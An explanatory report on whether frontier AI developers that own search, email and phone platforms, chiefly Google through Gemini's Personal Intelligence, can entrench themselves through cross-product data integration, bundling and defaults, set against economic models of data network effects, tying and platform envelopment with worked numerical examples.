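# Cross-product data integration and the entrenchment of frontier AI developers

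## What cross-product data integration is and who can do it

Cross-product data integration is the use of data from one of a company's products to train, personalise or improve another. For example, a company might let its AI assistant read a user's emails in its email service to answer a question, or train the assistant's model on what people type into its search engine. Personalisation within a single product is much older, but several frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, also own search engines, phone operating systems, email services or social networks, and now connect their assistants to them. OpenAI and Anthropic built their assistants without any older consumer product to draw on.

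The concern is entrenchment, meaning a lead that lasts even when rivals offer an equal or better product. A company that leads because its assistant is better is not entrenched, since a rival could overtake it by building a better one.

### Three uses of data, and an advantage that needs none

The word "data" covers three things that work differently. The first is training. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them on examples until the outputs improve. What the model learns this way is available to every user. Economists use the term "across-user learning" for cases where the pooled data of all users improves the product for everyone, such as a spelling checker that learns new words from millions of people's typing.

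Personal context is the user's own data, such as emails, files, searches and location, which the assistant reads when it answers, without any change to the model's parameters. For example, an assistant can give a user their car's number plate by finding a photograph of the car, but this doesn't improve anyone else's answers. This is within-user learning, in which a product gets better for one person by using that person's past data, as when a music service tailors its recommendations to a listener's taste.

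Feedback data is information about the quality of an answer, drawn from users' ratings, corrections, retries and follow-up messages. Developers usually train models on it, but unlike the facts and phrasing in an email, a "thumbs down" marks a particular answer as a failure. The August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that human reviewers read a subset of chats with the Gemini assistant, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. Any developer with users or a large staff can collect such feedback. In *I/O 2026*, a speech to developers, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), credited a "powerful feedback loop" for improvements to the Gemini 3.5 model. That loop relied on Google's own engineers, whose coding tools were processing more than three trillion tokens (word fragments)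 a day.

A single conversation can serve all three purposes, and the boundaries between them can be unclear. Google does not use chats to improve its models if the user has switched off a setting called Keep Activity. But if that user then submits feedback, Google also receives up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including any content from connected apps, and may use all of it to develop its services.

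Distribution is a separate advantage that requires no data. It means reaching people through products they already use, such as an app pre-installed on a phone, a button inside a popular program, or a feature that is on by default, so that users get it without choosing it. When Google extended Gemini in its Chrome browser to more countries in March 2026, the feature was on by default for organisations using its office software unless an administrator had already disabled it, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026). Cars are another outlet, with more than 250 million on the road that work with Android Auto, the system that puts a phone's apps on the dashboard, according to Google's *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*.

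A company can gain distribution for a product through tying or bundling, both of which attract some suspicion under competition law. Tying means supplying one product only with another, or on better terms with it, as when a printer accepts only its maker's ink. Bundling means selling or shipping several products as one package, such as a broadband contract that includes television. An email service open only to people who accept the company's AI assistant would be tied to the assistant. A phone sold with the assistant already installed is a bundle, even if the user can ignore the assistant and download another.

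### Google's Personal Intelligence

The clearest current example of personal context at scale is Personal Intelligence, which Google announced on 14 January 2026. It lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data when it answers. According to a Google help page from March 2026, Gmail access also covers Calendar and Drive, Search access also covers Maps and Shopping, and Photos access includes "insights derived from" the pictures. Gemini could already look things up in some of these products one at a time. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Gemini could now reason across all of them and volunteer suggestions.

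The main technical obstacle is the size of a user's data. Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, can take in about a million tokens at once, and a user's accumulated emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google white paper, calls the solution "context packing". The system selects the relevant pieces of data and puts them in the model's working memory, and the model writes its answer from those. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking and the flight time, then looks for past restaurant reservations and saved places. For general questions, the system skips these steps and replies faster.

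In the announcement *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, wrote that users need not send sensitive data elsewhere to get a personalised assistant because the data "already lives at Google". Woodward called this "a key differentiator".

Access to Personal Intelligence has widened quickly. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States, and in March opened it to Americans without a subscription in the Gemini app, Chrome and AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of Google Search (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). A wider international release followed, but Android Authority noted that it left out the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By September 2026 the Gemini app version was rolling out to adults with personal accounts worldwide,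 except in those places and Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* page. Work and school accounts do not qualify. The Search version had already reached nearly 200 countries and territories in May, with no subscription required, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, reported the launch in cars on 20 October, and Maldonado (2026), in *La IA de Gemini llega a los coches con Personal Intelligence*, noted that the EEA was again excluded.

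Users have to switch the feature on and can choose which products to connect. But according to Google's help page in March 2026, Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app required Keep Activity to be on, a setting that lets Google use saved chats to train its models. A user who wanted the within-user benefit therefore had to allow across-user learning as well.

Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly" on the Gmail inbox or the Photos library, and that training uses limited information such as prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obfuscate personal data. According to Venkatachary's paper from the same month, the training material also includes summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer the prompts. For the Search version, Google acknowledges that where an email or file is brief or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". It also advises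 people not to connect apps holding confidential information they would not want used for training. Disconnecting an app later does not delete what is already in the Search history. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google does not use personal data from the Photos app's own Gemini features to train generative models outside Photos.

Google does not feed whole inboxes into training, but fragments of connected emails and files can enter training when they are retrieved to answer a user's question. The record of the exchange may matter more for competition than the fragments. According to Woodward, the model learns to find a number plate when asked, rather than learning the plate itself. This skill transfers to every other user.

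### Who owns what

Google has the widest range of products to connect. Pichai said 13 of them have more than a billion users each, and Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) lists all 13, including Search, Android, Calendar and Authenticator. The table shows the main consumer products of eight companies.

| Company | Assistant | Main older consumer products | Personal context these can hold |
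|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Search, Android, Chrome, Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Photos, Maps, YouTube | Emails, files, photos, searches, location, viewing history |
| Meta | Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | Posts, social contacts, interests |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Windows, Office, Outlook, Edge, Bing, LinkedIn | Documents, emails, calendars, work history |
| Apple | Siri | iPhone and Mac operating systems, Safari, Mail, Messages, Photos | Messages, photos, contacts, app use |
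| Amazon | Alexa | Online shop, Echo speakers, Kindle, Prime Video | Purchases, household requests, reading and viewing |
| xAI | Grok | X (formerly Twitter) | Public posts, follows, reactions |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | None | Chats, and whatever users upload or connect |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Chats, and whatever users upload or connect |

Owning a product does not give a company full use of its data. Private WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta cannot read them in transit even though it runs the service, and much of the data on an iPhone stays on the device. Contracts limit what Microsoft and Google may do with business customers' files. The developers in the last two rows also have a way to get such data, since a user can give ChatGPT or Claude permission to read a Gmail account. According to Google's help pages, Gemini can also connect to products Google does not own,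 including Spotify, WhatsApp and GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

### The entrenchment claim in four links

The argument that all this will lock in a few firms is a chain:

1. The owner of a large consumer platform has data that rivals cannot get.
2. That data makes its assistant better.
3. A better assistant, or a pre-installed one, wins users.
4. Those users stay, and their data feeds the loop.

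The claim of exclusive data would fail if users could give the same data to any assistant on equal terms, or if rivals could get a good substitute from public sources, licences or their own users. Much depends on interoperability, the ability of a rival's product to use the same functions of a platform as the owner's product. A permission screen that lets Claude search a mailbox provides some interoperability, but not enough if the outside assistant gets slower or narrower access than the owner's, or cannot see the user's search and viewing history. Regulators can also reduce exclusivity, and the EU has issued orders to both Meta and Google on access for rivals.

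Whether the data improves the assistant is a separate question for each use. The case for using it in training and feedback would be weak if returns diminished so quickly that a developer with a few million users learned nearly as much as one with a billion. The case for using it as personal context would be weak if people shown answers with and without it did not prefer the personalised ones. Neither Woodward nor Venkatachary reports such a comparison. Woodward offers an anecdote about buying tyres for a minivan, and both acknowledge faults. Gemini may plan a whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who once bought tickets for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. More data about a person creates more chances for such errors, at least until the models handle it better.

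Distribution enters the chain at the third link and can sustain the later links even if the first two fail. If people use whatever assistant comes on their phone, a platform owner with a mediocre model and no useful data still gains users. Evidence against this would be people seeking out another assistant instead of using the pre-installed one, or returning to their old choice soon after someone changes their default. Evidence for it would include foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of the customers or inputs they need to compete. A platform owner could do this by reserving a phone's assistant button for its own product.

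A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a messaging app does when one's friends join. The relevant kind here is a data network effect, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. For example, a navigation app detects traffic jams using data from its drivers' phones. For an AI assistant, this loop depends on across-user learning, because only pooled data makes the assistant better for new users. If adding more pooled data stops improving the assistant, the loop stalls.

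Personal context also holds users through switching costs, which are the time, money or convenience a user loses by changing provider. Someone who moves to a new assistant has to teach it their preferences again, much as someone who changes banks has to redirect every standing payment. This can keep existing users in place even if new users gain nothing from their data. The argument fails if users can easily move their data, or if multihoming, the use of several competing services side by side, is as widespread as it is with taxi apps. Gemini already accepts chats imported from other AI services, which makes it easier to leave a rival for Google. Equally good tools for exporting chats and saved preferences would make it easier to leave Gemini. People who keep two assistants lose less by dropping one, and they supply feedback to both developers in the meantime.

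## Economic models of learning from user data

Economists who model data network effects agree that these effects can give a company a lead, but disagree about how long it lasts. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the learning curve, the relation between the amount of data a company has and the quality of its product.

### A worked learning curve

Suppose an assistant's quality, as a fraction of the maximum achievable with user data, is n/(n + K), where n is the number of users and K sets how fast learning saturates. A developer with K users is halfway to the maximum. If one developer has 900 million users and another has 100 million, the larger one has nine times as much data whatever the value of K.

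| K | Quality with 900 million users | Quality with 100 million users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 98.9% | 90.9% | 8.0 |
| 300 million | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50.0 |
| 1 billion | 47.4% | 9.1% | 38.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.8 |

With K at 10 million, both developers have learned nearly everything their users can teach them. With K at 1 billion, the larger developer's product is five times as good. The difference in quality is widest when K is 300 million and then narrows, because when K is very large even 900 million users teach a developer almost nothing.

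A market tips when one company's lead reinforces itself until that company has all or nearly all of the users. Suppose the smaller developer's underlying model gives it a 15-point advantage that doesn't come from user data. If K is 10 million, its assistant is 7 points better overall, so users move to it and the data gap closes. If K is 1 billion, its assistant is still 23 points worse, so users move to the larger developer and the gap widens. Each developer starts with the same amount of data in both cases, and only the shape of the curve differs. Researchers have measured these curves for real products, including search engines.

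### Learning from all users

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, add a learning curve to a model of price competition. An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers over an unlimited number of periods. Customers buy from one company in each period and can switch freely in the next. A product's value has a standalone part, which does not depend on data, and a learned part, which rises with the number of customers the company has served. The model assumes that customers are all alike, so the company with the better offer always takes the whole market. It is useful for working out which company that will be and how much better a rival must be to displace it.

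Winning customers today improves the product tomorrow, so both companies will sell below cost to attract them, up to the amount that the extra learning is worth. The winner then learns while the loser does not, and the same company goes on winning with growing ease. The entrant can prevent this only if its standalone advantage is at least as large as the incumbent's lead in learning, which is

(1 − δ) × the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of δᵗ × [f_I(N_I + t) − f_E(N_E + t)]

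Here f_I and f_E are the incumbent's and entrant's learning curves, N_I and N_E are the numbers of customers each has already served (counted in periods of sales), and δ is the present value of one dollar received a period from now. The formula compares a future in which the incumbent wins every period with one in which the entrant does.

Suppose that pooled data has added 40 points to the incumbent's quality and nothing yet to the entrant's, and that δ is 0.9. If the entrant would catch up after winning a single period, it needs a standalone advantage of only 4 points, because it can use low prices to make up for one poor period. If catching up would take ten periods, with no benefit from data until the end, it needs an advantage of 26 points.

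If the product is free, the entrant cannot undercut the incumbent. Customers who can switch at no cost then compare only the current quality of the two products, so the entrant needs the full 40 points. Hagiu and Wright show that the market can settle on the wrong company in this case, because no one takes future learning into account. Google and other developers offer free versions of their assistants, so this case may be closer to the consumer market than the one with prices. A well-funded entrant can still subsidise users in other ways, such as through generous usage limits.

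The incumbent's data does not protect it from an entrant whose learning curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer. An entrant that starts with less data still has the overall advantage if its product would be more valuable than the incumbent's once both had learned all they could, and if both companies care enough about the future.

Hagiu and Wright also study S-shaped learning curves, on which quality barely improves until a company has a minimum amount of data, then rises quickly and finally levels off. If neither company has reached that minimum, a new technique that lowers it for both strengthens the leader, whose advantage arrives sooner. Once quality is rising quickly for both, anything that brings them equally closer to the point where quality levels off helps the follower, because the leader has less time left to benefit from its lead.

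In this basic model, a lasting lead is not a market failure, because the winner is the company whose product creates more value over time, including the value of what it will learn. Customers gain little from that learning. The winner only has to match the loser's offer and keeps the rest as profit, and the loser has less reason to subsidise customers as it falls behind. Customers can therefore end up worse off as the winning product improves.

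### Learning from one user

For within-user learning, Hagiu and Wright keep the same model but let the learned part depend on how often a particular customer has used the product. The formula for the incumbent's lead stays the same, except that the customer's own history replaces the total number of customers. A new customer has no history with either company, so if both learn equally fast, the better standalone product wins. An existing customer faces a switching cost that grows the longer they stay, even without a contract or exit fee.

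In the earlier example, suppose K is 10 million, so the larger developer's assistant is 8 points better for everyone, and suppose an assistant's knowledge of its user adds up to 20 points, following the curve 20 × m/(m + 3), where m is months of use. That knowledge adds 10 points after three months and 16 after a year. Someone who has used the smaller developer's assistant for a year would gain 8 points by switching to the larger developer's but would at first lose 16. Someone who considers only the immediate effect would stay. The loss shrinks as the new assistant learns, though, so a patient user would come out ahead after about seven months. If users could take their history with them, there would be no loss.

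In this example the switching cost protects the smaller developer, because it favours whichever company already has the customer. A switching cost is also less profitable than a lead built on pooled data, because customers who plan ahead know that they will have less bargaining power later, so the winning company has to offer them a better deal at the start. Hagiu and Wright conclude that positions built on across-user learning should be easier to defend. If customers are short-sighted, however, the outcome is the same for both kinds of learning.

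The model starts each customer's history with the first purchase, but a company with older products can start it much earlier. When a Gmail user turns on Google's Personal Intelligence, Gemini can draw on years of email on the first day. In the example's terms, m is already large for Google and zero for a rival, unless the user connects the same mailbox to the rival's assistant. Personal context then helps win new users as well as keep old ones, so an entrant is at a disadvantage even with people who have never used an assistant.

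A different problem arises when a product learns from both pooled customer data and each customer's own history. Each customer then wants to use the product that others will use, to benefit from their data, but also wants to stay with one product to build up a personal history. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, choosing the entrant puts a customer at a disadvantage even if its product is better. Hagiu and Wright find that this can happen even when products and switching are free, and suggest that Google's search engine probably benefits from it. The smaller of the two benefits limits the incumbent's advantage. If either pooled data or personal history adds nothing, expectations no longer affect the outcome and the better product wins.

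### Tipping and connected markets

Hagiu and Wright do not consider a company that reuses data from one market in another. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, do. In their model two companies take turns to invest in quality, and their revenue is proportional to their share of users, as it would be for a free service that sells advertising. If one company's quality exceeds the other's by a full point on the model's scale, it gets every user. Raising quality by an amount x costs

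γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the company's market share in the previous period, γ is the difficulty of innovating and α is the importance of user data. Data therefore makes improvement cheaper, while in Hagiu and Wright's model it improves the product directly.

Prüfer and Schottmüller illustrate the model with α = 0.4 and γ = 1. At those values, an improvement of 0.1 costs 0.009 for a company with 90% of users and 0.041, more than four times as much, for a company with 10%. The leader therefore invests more and gains users, which makes its next improvement even cheaper.

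The market tips from almost any starting point if the companies compete for long enough. Both keep some users throughout only if the initial quality difference falls within a range narrower than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(T/2), where T is the number of periods. With the same values and 30 periods, that range is less than 0.13 wide, whereas both companies have users at the start for any difference between −1 and 1.

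Innovation then slows at both companies. The follower gives up because the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader has little reason to spend money improving a product whose users have no better alternative. The leader's data now serves mainly as a barrier to entry. An entrant with the same technology and no data would have to win more than half the market with its initial investment, and even one with better technology may fail or decide not to enter.

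Tipping depends on two assumptions about learning, the first being that quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would stall near the top and a follower that kept some users would catch up. The worked curve has a limit of 100%, and with K at 10 million both developers are close to it. The second assumption is that every extra point of market share cuts the cost of innovation by the same amount, so data never yields diminishing returns. At market shares of 90% and 10%, the smaller company's handicap is 0.32 for each unit of quality. If the market-share term followed the worked curve instead, the handicap would fall to 0.15 with K at 1 billion and to 0.03 with K at 10 million.

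Fast obsolescence also weakens the result. If quality decays without continued investment, the leader loses more than the follower because it has more quality to lose. With the values above, Prüfer and Schottmüller's proof of tipping requires products to keep at least 90.5% of their quality from one period to the next. AI models may not meet this condition, since newer ones can overtake them within months, although the economic model does not specify how long a period is.

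Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one lowers the cost of innovating in the other. They show that a company that becomes dominant enough in the first market will enter the second, as long as entry is not too expensive. It can take over the second market even if established firms there don't use data and its own product is worse at first, because its costs fall as it gains users and theirs do not. The company can then repeat the move in a third market, and they call this a "domino effect". Their example is Google Maps. Many searches concern places, so Google already knew a great deal about what people wanted from a map, while makers of paper maps had no comparable information.

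The prospect of a second market also gives a company more reason to invest in the first, and data from the second market can improve its product in the first. If an assistant's conversations improve a search engine, the company may profit from running the assistant even if the assistant would lose money on its own.

Prüfer and Schottmüller's domino effect is the closest formal counterpart to cross-product data integration, but they assume the connection between the markets and do not test for it. The effect would let Google extend its dominance from search to assistants only if search data made an assistant cheaper to improve and rivals could not match that saving with public text or their own users' chats. They also model only pooled data and leave personalisation to future research, so their model does not cover personal context.

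### Making companies share data

The two models lead to different advice on compulsory data sharing, a remedy if exclusive data is the problem. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the cause of tipping because both companies then innovate at the same cost. Both can stay in the market, and the leader's incentive to innovate does not fall. Sharing could still raise or lower welfare, since two companies now pay for similar research, but in their simulations it raises welfare when user data matters a lot to innovation. They doubt that banning tying would have the same effect, since the market in their model tips without any abusive conduct.

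Hagiu and Wright find that data sharing can hurt customers before any data changes hands. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to compete for customers now, so it cuts its subsidies, and the incumbent can charge more. Customers lose overall if the entrant was already close to winning, and gain if it was far behind. They lose in a wider range of cases under within-user learning, because companies were competing harder for each customer to begin with. In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright warn that privacy rules may also hurt customers.

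The models differ here because prices drive the result in one and are fixed in the other. Where assistants are free and subsidies are small, the loss that Hagiu and Wright describe is probably small. Paid subscriptions and business contracts are closer to their assumptions.

### The data flywheel in AI models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a different kind of learning, which they call the "data flywheel". It takes place at deployers, companies that build applications on someone else's model, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor. By running the application and watching how users respond, a deployer learns the model's strengths and failings and how best to adapt it. This makes the same family of models cheaper for the deployer to adapt next time, though the model itself does not improve. A deployer that switched to another family would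 have to relearn part of this.

The model has two periods. In the first, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools and rights it gives those who adapt its model. In the second, a rival developer appears and the deployer can switch. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, which leads to more use and more learning. But much of what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

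The best strategy for the developer depends on how strongly the deployer learns:

- With weak learning, keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- With stronger learning, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that switching stays expensive. This is Defend.
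- With very strong learning, it lowers the fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. The low fee encourages use, and the experience that the deployer builds up is enough to hold it. This is Dominate.

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger, so a developer that publishes a lot may be giving up on its customers or confident of keeping them. Forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire. A developer that was charging a low fee to build up the deployer's experience will raise it if full openness means losing the deployer anyway. The deployer then adapts the model less in the first period. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when this loss is larger than the later gain from easier adaptation of the rival's model. If the gain is larger, the requirement does no harm overall.

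The model also covers a merger between the developer and the deployer, which resembles a company building its own model into its own email service. The merged company charges itself no fee, so it adapts the model more. It also gives up the option of switching to a rival's model that might be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that consumers and the company both gain from the merger when learning is strong, but can lose when it is weak.

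These effects weaken if the deployer can reuse its experience with another model. The developer then finds it harder to keep the deployer, and the openness trap can disappear. How much experience carries over is an empirical question. Records of which answers users accepted or rejected should be useful with any model, while a prompt tuned to the quirks of one model may be of little use with another.

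### Hagiu and Wright on AI companies

In the Harvard Business Review article *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse* (2025), Hagiu and Wright judge that ChatGPT probably can't rely on data network effects to become dominant. They see more potential in cross-side network effects, in which users attract makers of add-on apps and the apps attract more users. This fits their view in *Data-enabled learning* that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

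The journal paper *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025) examines the risk of monopoly in the AI sector. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in the United States, cites it when discussing that risk. The Mercatus paper calls fears about AI companies' control over data "unjustified and overstated" and warns that pre-emptive antitrust action could harm innovation and competition.

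The doubts about ChatGPT's data advantage concern OpenAI, which has no older consumer products and whose user data is mostly chats. The same doubts apply to Google and Microsoft when they pool data across users, but not when they use a person's own data as context for serving that person.

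## Economic models of tying and defaults

Even without a data advantage, a platform owner can win users for its assistant by tying it to a product they already depend on. Economists have debated for decades whether a monopolist gains from tying.

### The single-monopoly-profit argument

Suppose a company has a monopoly on a base product, such as an office suite, that is worth 10 to each customer and costs nothing to supply. An assistant that works inside it adds 4. Supplying an assistant costs 2, and rivals sell one for 2. If the company sells only the base product, customers can buy a rival's assistant for 2 and have a combination worth 14, so they will pay the company up to 12. If the company sells the two products only as a package, it can charge 14 but has to spend 2 on the assistant, so it still earns 12.

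If a rival's assistant added 5 and still sold for 2, the company could charge 13 for the base product, and a tie would cost it 1. A monopolist therefore has reason to welcome good rivals. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, traces this argument to Aaron Director's circle at the University of Chicago and quotes a version by Richard Posner. In Posner's example, a customer will pay a dollar for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards. Cards sell for 1 cent each on the open market, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If the owner makes the customer buy its own cards at 10 cents each, it can charge nothing for the machine time. The Chicago economists concluded that companies tie for reasons other than extending a monopoly, such as saving costs or charging heavy users more.

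### Driving out a rival

The argument assumes that rivals will keep selling at cost whatever the monopolist does. Whinston considers a rival that also has fixed costs to recover from its sales. Suppose people can use an assistant without the base product, and the company has only one rival. The company's assistant costs 2 per customer to supply. The rival's is equally good and costs 1, plus fixed costs that come to 0.5 per customer if it serves everyone. With separate prices, the rival charges 2, wins every customer and makes 0.5 on each, while the company makes 10 on the base product.

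The company then redesigns its software so that it can only supply the two products together. Losing a customer to the rival's assistant now means losing the 10 as well, so the company will cut the price of the package as far as it has to. If the rival charges only 1, its customers gain 3, and the company can match that by selling the package, worth 14, for 11. The rival cannot recover its fixed costs and closes. The company then charges 14 and makes 12 per customer.

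If the rival had stayed, the company would have made only 9, so the tie is profitable only if it drives the rival out. The tie also has to be hard to reverse. Whinston finds that when all customers value the base product equally, the company gains nothing from a tie it can drop at any time. An assistant built into an operating system is closer to a lasting commitment than one included in a subscription plan. The assumption of fixed costs suits frontier AI well, since each new model requires another round of spending.

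The Chicago argument holds if nobody can use an assistant without the base product, because the monopolist can then profit from a good rival assistant by charging more for the base product. Whinston shows that the argument can fail if customers have an inferior substitute for the base product or another use for the assistant. People can use the same assistant on phones, laptops and browsers from different companies, so few base products are essential for using it.

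Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2024) find in *Tying with Network Effects* that tying can be profitable even if the company doesn't commit to it in advance and the rival stays in business. Suppose one customer values the company's base product at 15 and another at 10. The company charges 10 and sells to both, which leaves the first customer 5 better off. The company also sells an assistant, but a rival's assistant is worth 1 more to each customer, and whichever assistant both choose becomes worth 2 more to each of them. If the company prices its products separately, both customers choose the rival's assistant. Now suppose the company sells only a package of the two products, priced just under 11. The first customer values the base product enough to take the package whatever the other does. The second then takes it too, even if the rival's assistant is free, because nobody else would be using the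 rival's. The company makes almost 22 instead of 20. Across-user learning could create the extra 2 in value if pooled data improves an assistant enough.

### Protecting the base product

A monopolist may also tie products at a loss to protect its base product from a future substitute. Carlton and Waldman, in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, model a monopolist that may later face a challenger. The challenger starts by selling an add-on, and those sales help it cover the cost of entering the main market.

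When the rival's assistant adds 5, a tie costs the company 1 this year. Suppose that a year of sales would let this rival launch its own base product, cutting the company's profit to 4 the next year. Over the two years, the company then makes 17 without the tie (13, then 4) and 24 with it (12 each year). An assistant is a plausible challenger of this kind to a search company, since people can ask it questions they would otherwise type into a search engine.

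### Free products

The Chicago argument also assumes that prices can fall as far as competition pushes them, but the price of a free product cannot fall further. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints* (Choi and Jeon, 2019) studies a monopolist that ties its product to one that earns money from advertisers.

Suppose the base product is again worth 10, assistants cost nothing to supply, each assistant user brings in 3 in advertising, and the rival's assistant is better by 1. With separate prices, the company gives its assistant away and the rival charges 1. The rival wins all the users and makes 4 on each, while the company makes 10 on the base product. The company would normally pay users to switch, which would erode the rival's 3 in advertising revenue, but it cannot do so if prices cannot fall below zero.

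Tying gets around this limit. The company sells the package for 9, a discount of 1 to make up for the worse assistant, and collects the 3 from advertisers, so it makes 12. The rival would like to pay users to stay, but it can't set a price below zero either. If both companies could pay users, the rival would offer up to 3, and the company would have to cut the package price to 6. The company would then make 9 in total, which is less than it makes without the tie.

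The company gains 2 from the tie, each user gains 1 and the rival loses 4. The overall loss is 1 because everyone now uses the worse assistant. Choi and Jeon warn that the gain to users depends on all customers being alike. If customers differ, the rival's assistant may already be free, so the tie brings no price cut.

Prices stop at zero because paying people to use a product attracts users who only want the money. If Google paid for each search, people would write programs to search all day, and advertisers would get nothing from it. Credit card companies can offer cashback because they earn a fee on every purchase they reward. Paying people to talk to an assistant would attract the same kind of user and fill the feedback data with junk. A rival could still offer free extra features or higher usage limits, which would reduce the gain from tying.

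The revenue of 3 per user need not come from advertising. Choi and Jeon get a similar result when winning a user today brings in revenue later, through switching costs or network effects. But assistants cost money to run. If each user brings in 3 but costs 2 to serve, only 1 is worth capturing, and the 1 that the company gives up on the package price cancels it out.

### From ties to defaults

In these models, buying the package largely determines which assistant a customer uses. Choi, Jeon and Whinston note that their argument fails if customers buy the package and then use the rival's product anyway. A default is weaker than a tie in this respect, since anyone can download another free assistant. The value of a default depends on how many people don't switch. If 60% of phone owners keep the assistant that comes with the phone, and each user is worth 3, the default is worth 1.8 per phone.

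Rivals can bid for the default position, since they can pay a phone maker even where they can't pay users. Choi and Jeon point out that search engines compete mainly in this way. A rival that made 4 from each user would pay up to 2.4 per phone, so a phone maker with its own assistant would do better to sell the position than to keep it. This is the single-monopoly-profit argument applied to defaults, and it has similar exceptions. The phone maker might refuse the money if it expects the rival to threaten its main business later, or if it values the users' data at more than it would gain by selling. Even a fair auction would give the position to the assistant that earns most per user, which may not be the one people prefer.

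### Platform envelopment

The models so far concern whether a company can extend a monopoly from one market to another. In 2011 the management scholars Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne described a similar strategy, "platform envelopment", for entering a market that another platform already dominates. A company adds the functions of the other platform to its own and offers both to the users they share. Network effects protect the established platform at first, but they favor the entrant once users switch.

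Condorelli and Padilla (2020) recount in *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World* that the three scholars expected envelopment to work best between complementary products with many shared users. For weak substitutes, success depends on savings from producing both products, and for unrelated products it depends on both shared users and those savings. An assistant and an email service are complements, and many people use both. ChatGPT had the early lead among assistants, so Google was the newcomer in that market when it built Gemini into Gmail and Search, and its entry gave people more choice.

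Envelopment seldom removes the company under attack. *Does Envelopment through Data Advantage Call for New Regulation?* (Langus and Lipatov, 2021) cites an earlier study of 42 attempts, in which the newcomer displaced the established company in 4 cases, failed in 8, and went on competing with it in 30. These cases predate AI assistants, and the established companies that survived may still have lost most of their users.

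The target can defend itself by opening its platform to allies or by offering a similar package of its own. Langus and Lipatov interpret Android as a defense of this kind. In their account, Google could have lost mobile search to phone makers such as Apple or Nokia, so it built an operating system to carry its own services. Condorelli and Padilla use Android as an example of attack, with data from the two platforms helping to fund Google's entry into phones. Developers without older products have fewer ways to match a package, since they would first have to build or buy an email service or an operating system.

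### Privacy-policy tying

Condorelli and Padilla's own theory is the closest to cross-product data integration. They define privacy-policy tying as making a service conditional on accepting a privacy policy that lets the company combine the user's data from all its services. The service is tied to the user's consent, so the user need not buy or install a second product. That consent also gives the company a legal basis for combining the data.

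*Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying* (Condorelli and Padilla, 2024), published in the *Economic Journal*, presents a formal model of two markets with the same customers. In the primary market, such as search advertising, a company makes money by using data. In the secondary market, such as fitness trackers, a different company collects a lot of data, which gives whoever controls it an advantage in the primary market. The company that dominates the primary market enters the secondary one, sets prices below cost and requires users to consent to having their data from both markets combined. If it wins the users, it also keeps the tracker company from using their data to enter search advertising.

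The dominant company will usually win this contest because it has more to lose. Suppose search advertising is worth 100 to a monopolist, but only 30 to each of two competitors. The tracker company would gain 30 by entering with the data, while the monopolist would lose 70. In a bidding war for tracker users through low prices and free features, the tracker company can therefore spend up to 30 and the monopolist up to 70. The monopolist wins by spending slightly more than 30, which is profitable overall if its other costs of entering the tracker market are below 40. Condorelli and Padilla stress that this does not require "deep pockets", since the two companies may be equally profitable at the start.

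Tracker users gain from the price war, while people in the primary market lose a competitor that might have served them better. Consumers as a whole are certain to lose only if competition in the primary market matters more to them. In an interview in Compass Lexecon's *Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (2020), Padilla, who works for the consultancy, said that consumers typically end up worse off. Padilla added that the idea came from the German competition authority's case against Facebook, whose privacy policies seemed coercive, though it was not obvious how they harmed competition.

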